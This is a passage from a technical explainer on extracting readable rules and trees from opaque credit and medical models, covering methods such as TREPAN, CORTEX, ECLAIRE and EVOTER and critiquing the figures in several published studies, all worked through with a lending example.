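| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

The extracted trees beat the directly trained ones on every dataset, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. The gain was largest on the smallest dataset (303 heart patients) and smallest on the largest (20,000 DNA sequences), which is consistent with extra labels helping most where data are scarce. C4.5 chooses its splits greedily, and a modern method that searches for the best whole tree might have narrowed the gap. TREPAN's splits are also harder to read, because one m-of-n test can list several conditions. On the heart data, its 11.8 splits contained 20.8 conditions, compared with 17.5 for C4.5.

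### Unrealistic applicants

TREPAN draws each generated value from its column's distribution in the training data, but it draws each column separately, even though real columns are related. In the example, a quarter of the real applicants with a missed payment spend 25 per cent of income or less on debt. If 40 per cent of all applicants do, about 272 of the 680 generated applicants will too. This raises the share at that node from 25 to 35 per cent, and the tree may use its limited splits on kinds of people who rarely apply.

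The model's predictions for such people may also be arbitrary, because it was trained on few real cases like them. A tree that reproduces those predictions is faithful to the model, but the lender learns little about its customers from it. A refinement of TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at a node when the cases there differ significantly from those higher up the tree. This helps, but it still samples each column separately.

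Some extractors generate data that resembles real data even less. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) describes two, REFNE and C4.5Rule-PANE, that pick each feature's value at random from the feature's whole range. If debt payments can range from 0 to 100 per cent of income, 60 per cent of the generated applicants spend over 40 per cent of their income on debt, when the real share may be 20 per cent. If the extracted rules match the model for 99 per cent of applicants above that 40 per cent threshold and 88 per cent of the rest, their fidelity is 94.6 per cent on the generated applicants but would be only 90.2 per cent on real ones.

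Sampling the whole range makes sense if the rules must also hold for unusual applicants, for instance because the lender is about to enter a new market. For its present market, real applications are better than invented ones. The opaque model supplies the labels, so extraction doesn't need repayment outcomes. The lender can therefore include everyone it ever refused and everyone who withdrew, even though their applications are useless for training a default model.

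### CORTEX: when some disagreements cost more

TREPAN counts all disagreements with the model equally. If a leaf holds 80 applicants whom the model approves and 20 whom it refuses, the tree answers "approve" and the 20 refusals vanish from the rules. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, instead give each leaf the answer with the lowest total cost. For leaf $m$ and answer $k$ the cost is

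$$\text{cost}_m(k)=\sum_i N_{mi}\,C(i,k),$$

where $N_{mi}$ is the number of cases in the leaf to which the model gives answer $i$, and $C(i,k)$ is the cost of answering $k$ for such a case. Correct answers cost nothing. For the rest, CORTEX by default sets $C(i,k)=(N_i+N_k)/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of cases with answer $i$ in the whole dataset.

With 300 refusals and 1,700 approvals, the cost of missing a refusal is 2,000/300 = 6.67 and the cost of missing an approval is 2,000/1,700 = 1.18. In the leaf with 20 refusals, the total cost is 133 for "approve" and 94 for "refuse", so CORTEX labels the leaf "refuse". With only two answers, the default costs mean that a leaf gets "refuse" if refusals are more common in it than in the data as a whole, where they make up 15 per cent.

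These preset costs are not based on money. Suppose, as before, that a repaid loan earns $600 and a default costs $5,000, and that the model's scores are accurate. Approving Ben, whose risk of default is 14 per cent, against the model's decision loses $184 on average (0.86 × 600 − 0.14 × 5,000). Refusing Ana, whose risk is 4 per cent, gives up an average of $376. The cost of a disagreement therefore depends on the applicant as well as the type of error. The tree method that CORTEX builds on allowed a separate cost for each case, which would suit a lender better than CORTEX's single cost for each type of error.

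Kopanja and colleagues compared six extractors on eight datasets. On a credit dataset with 1,000 cases, the averages over 100 runs were:

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | 12 | 4.4 | 0.875 |
| Ordinary tree, weighted by class | 38 | 6.9 | 1.000 |
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 205 | 9.0 | 0.862 |
| REFNE | 570 | 1.9 | 0.651 |
| RxREN | 2 | 9.5 | 0.331 |
| TREPAN | 1,515 | 19.3 | 0.832 |

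CORTEX looks like a good compromise, but the fidelity figures are probably too high. Kopanja and colleagues trained the networks on 70 per cent of the data, built the rules from the remaining 30 per cent, and appear to have measured fidelity on that same 30 per cent. The ordinary tree scored 1.0 on all eight datasets, which is what we would expect if it had memorised the cases it was built from.

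The TREPAN row is also suspect. Its average rule count is between 1,505 and 1,530 on every dataset, whether there are two possible answers or 29, which suggests an error in the code or the counting. Vilone and Longo, whose implementation the CORTEX study reused, found that TREPAN produced small rule sets.

### No overall winner in 2021

Vilone and Longo compared five rule extractors that only query the model, using 15 datasets and eight measures, including fidelity, accuracy, number of rules and rule overlap. C4.5Rule-PANE was the most faithful and accurate but produced by far the largest rule sets. REFNE allows at most three conditions in a rule, so it often left cases undecided, and on a chess dataset it found no acceptable rules. RxREN and its variant RxNCM produced the fewest rules, but the rules overlapped heavily because both methods examine one input at a time. TREPAN offered the best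 balance between small size and non-conflicting rules, though on ten of the 15 datasets its rules never predicted some of the possible answers.

Vilone and Longo ranked the extractors on each measure and used the Friedman test to check whether some methods rank consistently higher than others. The p-value fell below the usual 5 per cent threshold for only one dataset, on credit card defaults in Taiwan. They concluded that no method is always superior.

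That conclusion is reasonable, but the test supports it only weakly. The test gives every measure the same weight, so an extractor that comes first on fidelity and last on size ends up in the middle. A lender that cares mostly about fidelity could still clearly prefer one extractor. The test that pooled all the datasets returned a value of −1,414, which must be a mistake, since the Friedman statistic cannot be negative.

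### Reading a network's hidden layers

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each unit in a hidden layer, which sits between the inputs and the output, uses the numbers from the previous layer to compute its own number, called its *activity*. Decompositional methods extract rules that link the inputs to these activities and the activities to the answer.

Older methods for deep networks, such as DeepRED, work backwards from the output. They might first find that the network outputs "refuse" when unit 7 is above 0.6, unit 9 is above 0.1 and unit 12 is below 0.2. They then replace each condition with rules about the previous layer. If each condition needs four rules, combining them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the number multiplies again at the layer before that. Running time can therefore grow exponentially.

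Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication by replacing the whole "if" part of a rule at once. Their method, ECLAIRE, does the following for every hidden layer:

1. Run all the training cases through the network, and record the layer's activities and the network's final answers.
2. Fit rules that predict the answers from the activities, using a tree algorithm.
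3. For each of these rules, mark which training cases satisfy its whole "if" part.
4. Fit new rules that predict the marks from the original inputs, and attach the old rule's answer to them.

For the lender, the three conditions on units 7, 9 and 12 might hold for 230 applicants. A small tree fitted to the original columns might show that most of them missed a payment and have debt over 25 per cent. ECLAIRE then adds "if the applicant missed a payment and debt is over 25 per cent, refuse" to its rule set, without describing unit 7 on its own.

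Because ECLAIRE relates each layer directly to the inputs, it can process the layers in parallel. With the tree algorithm that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, the running time grows at most in proportion to $dN^3m$, where $d$ is the number of hidden layers, $N$ the number of cases and $m$ the size of the widest layer. The growth is no longer exponential, but because $N$ is cubed, ten times as many loans could take up to 1,000 times as long.

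They report that, on six tasks including breast cancer prognosis and particle detection, their method produced smaller and more accurate rule sets than the two earlier methods that work on any deep network, using a tiny fraction of the computation. They tried several settings for each method and reported the best result, which probably overstates how well they all perform.

ECLAIRE combines the rules from all layers by majority vote and gives a default answer when no rule matches. This is awkward for an audit because a decision may not come from any single rule. If three of the rules that match Ben are for refusal and two are for approval, a reader has to find all five to see why he was refused.

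*A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization* (Contreras, Marini and colleagues, 2022) presents DEXiRE, a method that turns each hidden unit's activity into "on" or "off", so that rules about a layer become logical statements such as "unit 7 on and unit 12 off". The method finds these statements for the hidden layers, fits rules that link the first hidden layer to the inputs, and substitutes them back until only inputs and answers remain. It also uses the pattern of active units for each answer to discard units that contribute nothing. Contreras and colleagues report that DEXiRE produces shorter rules than ECLAIRE and runs faster. The risk is losing information, because units often work in degrees and the rules cannot recover what the rounding removed. A later variant, DEXiRE-EVO, uses simulated evolution.

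### Choosing rules from a forest or a boosted model

In a forest or a boosted model, every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is already a rule, but the difficulty is that there are so many. The ten income rules of Liu and colleagues came from a model with 32,000 rules. Their method chooses among the nodes of all the trees at once and uses the path to each chosen node as a rule, so nodes nearer the top give shorter rules.

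Let $M_j$ be the list of node $j$'s predictions for the training cases, with zeros for cases that do not reach it, and let $w_j$ be the node's weight. The method chooses the nodes and weights that minimise

$$\tfrac12\Bigl\|y-\sum_j M_j w_j\Bigr\|^2+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

Here $y$ is the list of real outcomes. The second term discourages large weights, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly. Only chosen nodes may have a weight, and no chosen node may lie below another in the same tree. Each node has a score, and the chosen nodes' scores may total at most $K$. If every node scores 1, $K$ limits the number of rules. If a node's score equals its depth, $K$ limits the total number of conditions, so $K = 12$ allows four rules with three conditions each or six with two.

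Earlier methods were less flexible. RuleFit, from 2008, selects rules but leaves each at its full length, while ForestPrune shortens trees but cannot select individual rules. The newer method's flexibility makes its search hard, because 1,000 trees of depth three have about 10,000 nodes, and commercial solvers have difficulty with that many. Liu and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm for the problem and a faster approximate one without guarantees. They recommend running the method with several budgets to see where accuracy levels off. In one of their examples, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and barely changed after that.

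A lender that wants a surrogate could replace the real outcomes in $y$ with the ensemble's own scores. Either way the result is a weighted sum, so the lender adds the contributions of all the matching rules and compares the total with a cut-off. Liu and colleagues suggest printing this sum as a scorecard, a format credit officers already know.

A *born-again tree* is a single tree that gives the same answer as a whole forest on every possible input, so a firm could replace the forest with it without changing any decisions. An exact tree always exists because a forest uses a finite number of thresholds. These thresholds divide applicants into boxes, and everyone in the same box gets the same answer. With 2 thresholds for missed payments, 20 for debt and 10 for time in the job, there are 3 × 21 × 11 = 693 boxes, and a tree can merge neighbouring boxes that share an answer. With 23 columns and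 only four thresholds each, there are about 12 quadrillion boxes.

Even very simple forests can need large born-again trees. Suppose that each tree in a forest checks one yes-or-no mark against the applicant, a different mark for each tree, and the majority decides. The single tree has to keep checking marks until one side has won:

| Trees in the forest | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact single tree |
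|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 |
| 21 | 42 | 705,432 |

Checking the marks in a different order does not make the tree smaller, because every mark counts equally in the vote. Forests trained on real data usually test the same few columns repeatedly, so their exact trees can be much smaller than this.

### When no short rule set can match the model

The forest of 21 marks also can't be written as a short list of ordinary if-then rules. Suppose the lender writes only refusal rules and approves everyone else. A rule that never refuses wrongly must require at least 11 marks, so an applicant with exactly 11 needs a rule naming those 11. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 marks from 21, and the lender needs a rule for each. A single m-of-n test that refuses anyone with at least 11 of the 21 marks expresses the same policy. Whether a short description exists therefore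 depends on the kinds of conditions the rules may use.

Numerical inputs cause a similar problem when the model weighs one against another. Suppose it refuses anyone whose debt exceeds their job stability, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Its boundary is a diagonal line, which rules with fixed thresholds can only approximate with a staircase. If applicants are spread evenly, $n$ refusal rules can reach a fidelity of $1-1/(4n)$. Ten rules reach 97.5 per cent, 25 reach 99 per cent, and 250 reach 99.9 per cent. No finite number of these rules reaches 100 per cent, but a single rule comparing debt with job stability would.

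These limits apply to rules that must match the model on every possible input. If hardly any applicant has more than three of the 21 marks, even the rule "approve everyone" has nearly perfect fidelity on actual applicants.

### When a short tree exists but is hard to find

Even if a small tree matches the model exactly, an extractor may miss it. Suppose the model refuses applicants who have exactly one of two marks, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree with four leaves reproduces this rule exactly. But splitting on either mark alone leaves both sides half refusals and half approvals, so a greedy method has no basis for starting with either.

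*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies when extraction can be done efficiently. The extractor receives the model $f$, including its parameters, and a sample of cases from an unknown distribution. It must return a simpler model $g$, such as a small tree, that is unlikely to disagree with $f$ on a new case from that distribution. Learning from data is the same problem without access to $f$.

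Being able to query a model helps a lot if the model uses only a few of its inputs. Suppose it has $d$ yes-or-no inputs but depends on just $k$ of them. Learning such a function from noisy examples probably takes on the order of $d^k$ steps, which is a billion when $d=1{,}000$ and $k=3$. An extractor that can query the model needs a number of runs that grows only with $k\log d+2^k$. Roughly, it finds two cases that get different answers, then repeatedly halves the set of inputs on which they differ until it has isolated one that matters.

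For decision trees in general, Boix-Adserà cites a proof that finding the small tree from queries alone is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. TREPAN's greedy search is a practical response to this difficulty, but it comes with no guarantee.

Boix-Adserà shows that a network's internals can make the problem tractable under one condition, the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds here if, for every partial path through the hidden tree, such as "missed a payment and debt over 25 per cent", some weighted sum of the network's unit activities equals 1 when the path's conditions are true and 0 when they are not. The weights must also not be too large. The algorithm then has two phases:

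1. Test each single condition by trying to fit such a weighted sum. Keep the conditions that fit, extend each by one more condition, and test again.
2. Among all trees built from the surviving paths, find the one that agrees best with the network, solving each branch separately and reusing the answers.

The search stays small because a network with limited activities and weights can represent only a limited number of paths in this way. For arbitrary data, the running time still at least doubles with each extra level of the tree, so the guarantee is useful only for shallow trees.

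Boix-Adserà trained networks to imitate random trees over 100 yes-or-no inputs, then tried to recover the trees. For trees of depth five, keeping the best 1,000 candidates at each level produced trees that agreed with the originals on 97 to 100 per cent of inputs, after testing about 0.02 per cent of all possible paths. When only ten candidates were kept, agreement fell to 69 to 81 per cent. The experiments show that the hypothesis can hold in trained networks, but each of these networks had learned from a small tree. Nobody knows in advance whether a credit model contains a small tree, and Boix-Adserà notes that networks do learn functions that no small tree represents.

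A second result is that if the simpler family can match every model in question to any desired accuracy, an extractor needs only on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ cases to get the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For an error of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, that is 300 times some constant, however complicated the model is. The result does not limit computing time, and it does not hold when the simpler family cannot match the models that closely. Extraction may then need far more cases, and for some families no finite number is enough.

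Low fidelity can therefore mean either that no short rule set exists or that the extractor missed it, and the two problems call for different remedies. The lender can get a clue to which it is by raising the size limit step by step and adding other kinds of conditions, such as m-of-n tests or comparisons between columns. If fidelity rises slowly with the size limit, as it does for the staircase, and then jumps when a new kind of condition is added, the original kinds of conditions could not express the model's logic briefly. If a different extractor does much better at the same size with the same kinds of conditions, the first one missed a better rule set.

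## Evolving rule sets

A greedy extractor can miss a short rule set because it builds its rules one split at a time. *Evolutionary* methods work with complete rule sets instead. They score many candidates, combine and alter the better ones, and repeat. EVOTER, which Shahrzad and colleagues developed at Cognizant AI Labs (the research group of an IT services company) and the University of Texas at Austin, uses this loop:

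1. Create a population of random rule sets, often 100, each ending in a default.
2. Score every rule set on the task. The score is called its *fitness*.
3. Choose parents by *tournament selection*, which draws a few rule sets at random and keeps the fittest.
4. Produce a child by *crossover*. The child may take its first rules from one parent and the rest from the other, or pick each rule at random from either parent. It may also copy one parent and add conditions from the other parent's rules for the same decision.
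5. *Mutate* the child by changing a threshold or a comparison, adding or dropping a condition, reordering the rules, or changing the default. The program rejects a change that creates a contradiction, such as requiring both no missed payments and two or more.
6. Prune rules and conditions that do nothing, then return to step 2.

Crossover can solve the problem that the greedy tree could not, where the model refuses applicants with exactly one of two marks, A and B. Suppose all four combinations of marks are equally common and the default is "approve". A rule set whose only useful rule is "if A and not B, refuse" agrees with the model on 75 per cent of applicants. So does one with "if B and not A, refuse". Both beat "approve everyone", which scores 50 per cent, so both are likely to become parents. A child that inherits both rules scores 100 per cent. However, crossover is not guaranteed to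 pair these two parents, and two runs on the same data can return different rules.

### Pruning rules that never fire

Evolved rule sets accumulate unnecessary rules. Shahrzad and colleagues suggest that the extra rules help the search by making a mutation less likely to break the rule set. But they also make the rule set harder to read, so EVOTER counts how many times each rule's conditions are true, excludes rules with a count of zero from breeding, and can delete them at the end. On a heart-failure task, deleting them cut one rule set from 46 rules to 28, plus the default.

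Shahrzad and colleagues call the shorter set functionally equivalent, but that is certain only for the 300 or so patients used for the count. A deleted rule for a rare combination of symptoms might have applied to the next patient. A lender that prunes this way should check whether the case each deleted rule describes could occur.

The count also misses some rules that never determine a prediction. One printed EVOTER rule set predicts blood pressure using the first rule that matches. Its third rule predicts "low" whenever the current mean pressure is below 72.75. The twelfth and sixteenth rules predict "low" under the same condition plus one more, so the third rule or an earlier one always applies before them. The sixth rule makes the seventh redundant in the same way. These rules probably survived because their conditions are sometimes true, which raises their counts even though an earlier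 rule has already decided the case.

### What the rules are scored against

The same loop can produce rules with very different meanings, depending on how it calculates fitness:

| Source of the score | Example for a lender | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Past outcomes | predict which borrowers will repay | the rules fit what happened |
| An outcome predictor | choose which repayment plan to offer | a model expects the choices to work |
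| An opaque model's answers | reproduce the present scoring model | the rules agree with that model |

Only the last of these is rule extraction. A firm needs an outcome predictor when its decision affects the result, because its records contain only the result of the action it took. A lender that offers a struggling customer a payment holiday never finds out what would have happened without one. *Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2025) describes a two-stage method. A learned model $\hat f(x,a)$ first estimates the outcome of taking action $a$ for case $x$. An evolutionary search then optimises the rule set $\pi$ to maximise the average of $\hat f(x,\pi(x))$, possibly subject to limits on cost or safety.

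### EVOTER's grammar

A condition in a decision tree compares one input with a fixed threshold. An EVOTER condition can compare two inputs. It can also multiply each input by a coefficient between 0 and 1, raise it to a power of up to three, and use its value from up to nine time steps earlier. A single condition can therefore express "debt exceeds job stability", the diagonal boundary that fixed-threshold rules could only approximate with a staircase.

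The clearest example is cart-pole, a standard simulation in which a program keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. The inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Within five generations EVOTER reliably found solutions, of which one was:

- If 0.11 × (cart velocity)³ < 0.87 × (pole angle), push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

This policy keeps the pole up indefinitely from the standard test positions. Shahrzad and colleagues also fitted a four-level decision tree to the rule's decisions, which could only approximate the curved boundary with blocks. They then repeated the experiment with an outcome predictor trained on 100 examples of actions, and evolution returned nearly the same rule. Dividing by the coefficients puts the boundary at (velocity)³ = 7.9 × angle in the first version and 5.6 × angle in the second.

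As printed, both versions seem to push the cart the wrong way. In the simulator's usual convention, a positive angle means the pole leans right, so the cart has to move right to get back under it. The rules evidently worked, so someone probably swapped the labels. An outsider can notice this much more easily from two lines of text than from a neural network's weights.

The time lags matter in the blood-pressure task, which is to predict dangerously low pressure in intensive-care patients half an hour ahead. Training EVOTER on records from about 4,000 patients took 1,000 computers several days. Its rules caught 96 per cent of the dangerous episodes but raised false alarms in 39 per cent of the other cases. Emergency physicians found the conditions in the rules meaningful, but the false alarms are still a problem.

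### Accuracy and size on four classification tasks

Shahrzad and colleagues also evolved rules directly on past outcomes, training on 70 per cent of each dataset and testing on the rest. The last two datasets contain smartphone sensor data on people's movements, the first as 561 summary features and the second as 1,152 raw readings. "Size" is the number of splits for trees and forests and the number of conditions for EVOTER.

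| Dataset | Accuracy: tree / forest / EVOTER | Size: tree | Size: forest | Size: EVOTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 50 | 525 | 5 |
| Breast cancer | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 127 | 2,014 | 5 |
| Movement, summary features | 0.96 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 262,143 | 41,184,451 | 35 |
| Movement, raw readings | 0.92 / 0.94 / 0.93 | 2,097,151 | 587,779,267 | 61 |

The accuracies are close, and 35 conditions for telling six activities apart is impressively few. But the two largest tree sizes can't be right. Each split must leave at least one training case on either side, so a tree trained on $n$ cases has at most $n-1$ splits. Training on 70 per cent of the 10,299 movement cases, or about 7,209, allows at most 7,208 splits. The reported sizes equal $2^{18}-1$ and $2^{21}-1$, the numbers of splits in trees where every branch continues to the 18th or 21st level. The breast-cancer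 figure, 127, is $2^7-1$. The program seems to have calculated the number of splits from each tree's depth, as if every branch reached that depth. The paper's appendix explains its complexity scores but not how the splits were counted, so this is only the most likely explanation.

The error affects those scores too. One of them, AIC, adds twice the number of parameters to a penalty for mistakes, and a lower score is better. On the summary features, the tree scores 552,635 and EVOTER 28,580. The impossible split count accounts for 524,286 of the tree's score. If the tree made the same mistakes with the maximum of 7,208 splits, it would score about 42,800, and with 115 splits it would tie with EVOTER. EVOTER's rules may well be simpler, but the published gap of several orders of magnitude is not evidence that they are.

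EVOTER's own figures contain a smaller apparent discrepancy. On the raw readings, its rule sets reportedly used 142 different features on average, but the average rule set had 61 conditions with at most two features each, which allows at most 122. Counting conditions also favors EVOTER over decision trees, since one condition can contain two features, two coefficients and an exponent, while a tree split has one feature and one threshold.

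*SupRB in the Context of Rule-based Machine Learning Methods* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2023) reports more believable tree sizes. Their method, SupRB, evolves rules one at a time, then evolves a selection of them. Each rule contains a linear formula for the cases it covers, and SupRB combines the predictions of overlapping rules. The table shows average squared errors on four engineering datasets. A model that always predicted the mean would score about 1.

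| Target | Error: SupRB / tree / forest | SupRB rules | Tree leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output | 0.07 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 3 | 556 |
| Aerofoil noise | 0.16 / 0.27 / 0.06 | 33 | 68 |
| Concrete strength | 0.14 / 0.17 / 0.09 | 28 | 111 |
| Cooling load of buildings | 0.03 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 12 | 27 |

SupRB beat the tree on three of the four datasets with fewer rules than the tree had leaves, though the forest was clearly more accurate on aerofoil noise and concrete. But SupRB's rules are long. For concrete, which has eight inputs, each rule needs 16 limits, eight slopes and a constant, so 28 rules contain 700 numbers. A tree with 111 leaves has 110 splits and 111 predictions, or about 330 numbers if each split counts as a feature and a threshold. Whether the rules are simpler than the tree depends on whether a reader finds a few long rules easier to follow than many short ones.

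### Faster evolution on graphics chips

Evolution is slow because every generation has to score every candidate on all the data. *GPU-Accelerated Rule Evaluation and Evolution* (Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2025) presents AERL, a version of EVOTER that stores rules as tables of numbers. Each row holds one condition's weights on the inputs, and the condition's threshold is stored separately. A graphics chip (GPU) can then check many conditions at once by matrix multiplication. In tests on one breast-cancer dataset, this was at least five times as fast as using an ordinary processor.

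The numerical form also allows gradient training, the method used for neural networks. AERL temporarily replaces each sharp true-or-false test with a smooth curve so it can calculate which small changes to the weights would reduce the errors. Evolution determines which inputs appear together in a rule, and gradient training adjusts the numbers. Adding gradient training made the population improve significantly faster. Gradient training alone raised one random rule set's accuracy from 21 to 92 per cent.

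The tuning kept the same inputs together in the same rules of that rule set, but it reversed the direction of three of the five comparisons. One condition had required a cell measurement to be more than 0.38 times another, and now requires it to be less than 7,275.88 times the other. Shahrzad and Miikkulainen say that the tuning left the rule set's logical structure intact, but a credit officer who had approved the first version of such a rule would have to review it again from scratch.

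It is still unclear whether AERL's evolutionary approach can handle a bank's data. The test dataset has only a few hundred patients, and selection, crossover and mutation still run on the CPU. *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)* (Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 papers, including those on EVOTER and AERL, and still lists large inputs and datasets as a challenge for the field.

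### When the score is only a forecast

Shahrzad and colleagues base their strongest claim about how readability affects performance on two medical tasks, in which they evolved rule sets and neural networks against the same outcome predictor. In heart-failure prevention, the best rule sets averaged a death rate of 10.8 per cent over ten runs and the best networks averaged 10.7 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

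No patient received either treatment policy, so the death rates are estimates from a random forest. Its predictions had a Matthews correlation of 0.33 with real deaths, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If 30 out of 100 patients died, for example, a predictor that flagged 30 people would have a correlation of 0.33 if it caught 16 of the deaths and missed 14. A difference of a tenth of a point in such a predictor's estimates is very weak evidence of which policy would save more lives.

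The "interventions" are also odd, because they are test results that a doctor can't simply set to a chosen value. The rules choose between ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, and serum creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. A dataset can show that patients with a low ejection fraction die more often without showing what would happen if someone raised it. The experiment does support a narrower claim, that rules can optimise this predictor's score about as well as a small neural network can.

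On the diabetes task, the rules choose among 21 drug treatments for hospital patients to avoid readmission and achieve a good discharge. The networks did better on both readmission (p = 0.0012) and discharge (p = 0.0327). Shahrzad and colleagues call the difference small and barely significant because the confidence intervals overlap. The margin does look small, but the confidence intervals of two averages can overlap even when the difference between them is well established, and the p-value of 0.0012 for readmission is not borderline.

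They also highlight one rule set under which 99 per cent of patients were predicted to go home and avoid readmission. In the hospital records, 78 per cent went home and 60 per cent avoided readmission. The predictor behind this forecast classified about 80 per cent of real test cases correctly. The paper also says that evolution raised the no-readmission rate from 29 to 49 per cent, and doesn't explain how this fits with the 99. Perhaps the lower figures are averages over the whole population of rule sets. In their 2025 summary, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen write that the top policy "achieved" 99 per cent, which turns a forecast into a result. (The plain-English version of these rules, by a domain expert, contains mistakes of its own.)

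A very favourable forecast should make a reader more suspicious, because evolution selects rule sets that the predictor overrates as well as those that make good decisions. Suppose a lender tries 1,000 rule sets that would all lead to a default rate of 10 per cent, and the predictor's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best-looking rule set will appear to have a default rate of about 6.8 per cent, although it is no better than the others. Evolution can produce a larger error than this simple search, because it breeds new rule sets from the overrated ones and so finds more cases where the predictor is too optimistic. The diabetes experiment scored 100 rule sets in each of 40 generations.

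The records can also bias the predictor in ways that more data won't fix. If staff gave payment holidays mainly to customers in the worst trouble, those customers will have defaulted more often, and the predictor may predict that payment holidays raise the risk of default. Evolution will then produce a readable rule against offering them. An auditor can read the rule but can't tell from its wording that the reason behind it is false.

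Shahrzad and colleagues recommend judging a candidate by the average performance of similar candidates. They assume that similar rules should perform similarly, so a lucky score stands out. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a bias that all the similar candidates share. A second predictor, trained on separate records, would catch some of the remaining errors. To learn what the rules achieve in practice, though, a firm has to try them, ideally on a small random group of customers while others continue under the old policy.

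This danger is smaller when the rules only imitate an opaque model, because a high fidelity score on fresh applications directly measures how closely they match it.

### Evolving rules to imitate a model

Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004), in *The Truth is in There*, presented G-REX, which extracts rules from opaque models by *genetic programming*, a method that evolves whole programs or logical expressions. The fitness function can reward what the user wants from the rules, such as agreement with the model and short length. If it scores the rules against real outcomes instead of the model's answers, the extractor becomes an ordinary rule learner. König, Johansson and Niklasson (2008) also used G-REX this way in *Using Genetic Programming to Increase Rule Quality*.

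That swap allows a direct test of whether imitation helps. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, ran EVOTER on three medical datasets, once with the real outcomes and once with a neural network's answers. They trained on the middle 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the data and tested separately on similar cases and on cases with extreme values. Averaging their accuracies over the nine combinations of dataset and split gives:

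| Method | Similar cases | Extreme cases | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.864 | 0.775 | n/a |
| Rules from real outcomes | 0.838 | 0.810 | 114 |
| Rules from the network's answers | 0.844 | 0.825 | 100 |
| Rules from real outcomes, favouring short sets | 0.847 | 0.828 | 7 |
| Rules from the network's answers, favouring short sets | 0.847 | 0.826 | 6 |

When short rule sets were not rewarded, rules evolved to imitate the network predicted real outcomes slightly better than rules evolved directly on those outcomes in 15 of 18 comparisons. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the data, so the evolved rules fit less of it. When they also rewarded short rule sets, this advantage disappeared, and the imitating rules did better in only eight of the 18 comparisons. Limiting the size of the rule sets seems to have prevented them from fitting noise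 just as well, and it made them far easier to read. A lender with plenty of repayment records might therefore get equally good short rules without training a network.

Kodavanti and colleagues used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for pursuing two aims at once, to favour short rules without fixing their length in advance. It keeps every rule set that no other beats on both accuracy and size, and prefers those with few others close to them on these measures, so that the population doesn't settle on one length. They then picked the most accurate candidate from each run, apparently using accuracy on similar test cases, which would make the short rules' figures in that column of the table slightly too high.

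The rules beat the network on extreme cases, which is interesting for lenders because they may face applicants unlike their past customers. But the network was small and the rules' lead was uneven. On breast cancer, the rules led by 15 points when training used the middle 80 per cent of the data, but the network led by five when training used the middle 95 per cent.

Kodavanti and colleagues also tried extraction without the original data, by drawing each input at random from its whole range. Accuracy on similar cases fell from 0.844 to 0.806 on average, and by 7.5 points in the worst case. They attribute the drop to the rules partly copying the network in regions with few real patients, where its answers were poor. REFNE and the other extractors that generate unrealistic applicants have the same weakness.

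### Default rules for Italian companies

*Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues, 2026) is the largest credit example of evolutionary extraction. It uses accounts from 2015 to 2024 for 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms, of which 6,695 defaulted. Each record describes one firm in one year, and each model predicts whether the firm will default in the next. Only 1.4 per cent of records precede a default, so the study measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defaults caught and the share of healthy firms correctly passed. Guessing would give 0.5. XGBoost reached 0.901, a random forest 0.880, a neural network 0.852 and logistic regression 0.551.

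At face value, this is a much stronger case for an opaque model than the FICO data provided, but the logistic regression is suspiciously weak. It ranked firms by risk barely better than chance, although banks have predicted default from such ratios for decades. Fabbretti and colleagues also cite an earlier study of small Italian firms that found only a moderate advantage for machine learning. They coded categories such as region and sector as ordinary numbers, which may explain part of the gap, because a tree can divide those numbers into groups while a linear formula must treat them as a scale. They also report no optimal tree, additive model or directly trained rule list, so the study doesn't show that the task needs an opaque model.

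They then extracted rules from XGBoost with DEXiRE-EVO, which evolves a population of 120 rule lists for up to 500 generations. It uses NSGA-II to favor rule lists that match XGBoost's predictions, measured by balanced accuracy, and that use the inputs that matter most according to Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), a feature attribution method. Every rule predicts that a firm will default, and a firm that matches no rule is classified as "no default".

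Mean fidelity was 0.856 over three versions of the dataset, a modest gain over the 0.832 of the older DEXiRE method. Because defaults are so rare, there can still be many false alarms at this balanced score. XGBoost itself predicted defaults least well on the version without data on the wider economy, yet fidelity was highest there, at 0.859, possibly because a model that has learned less is easier to imitate.

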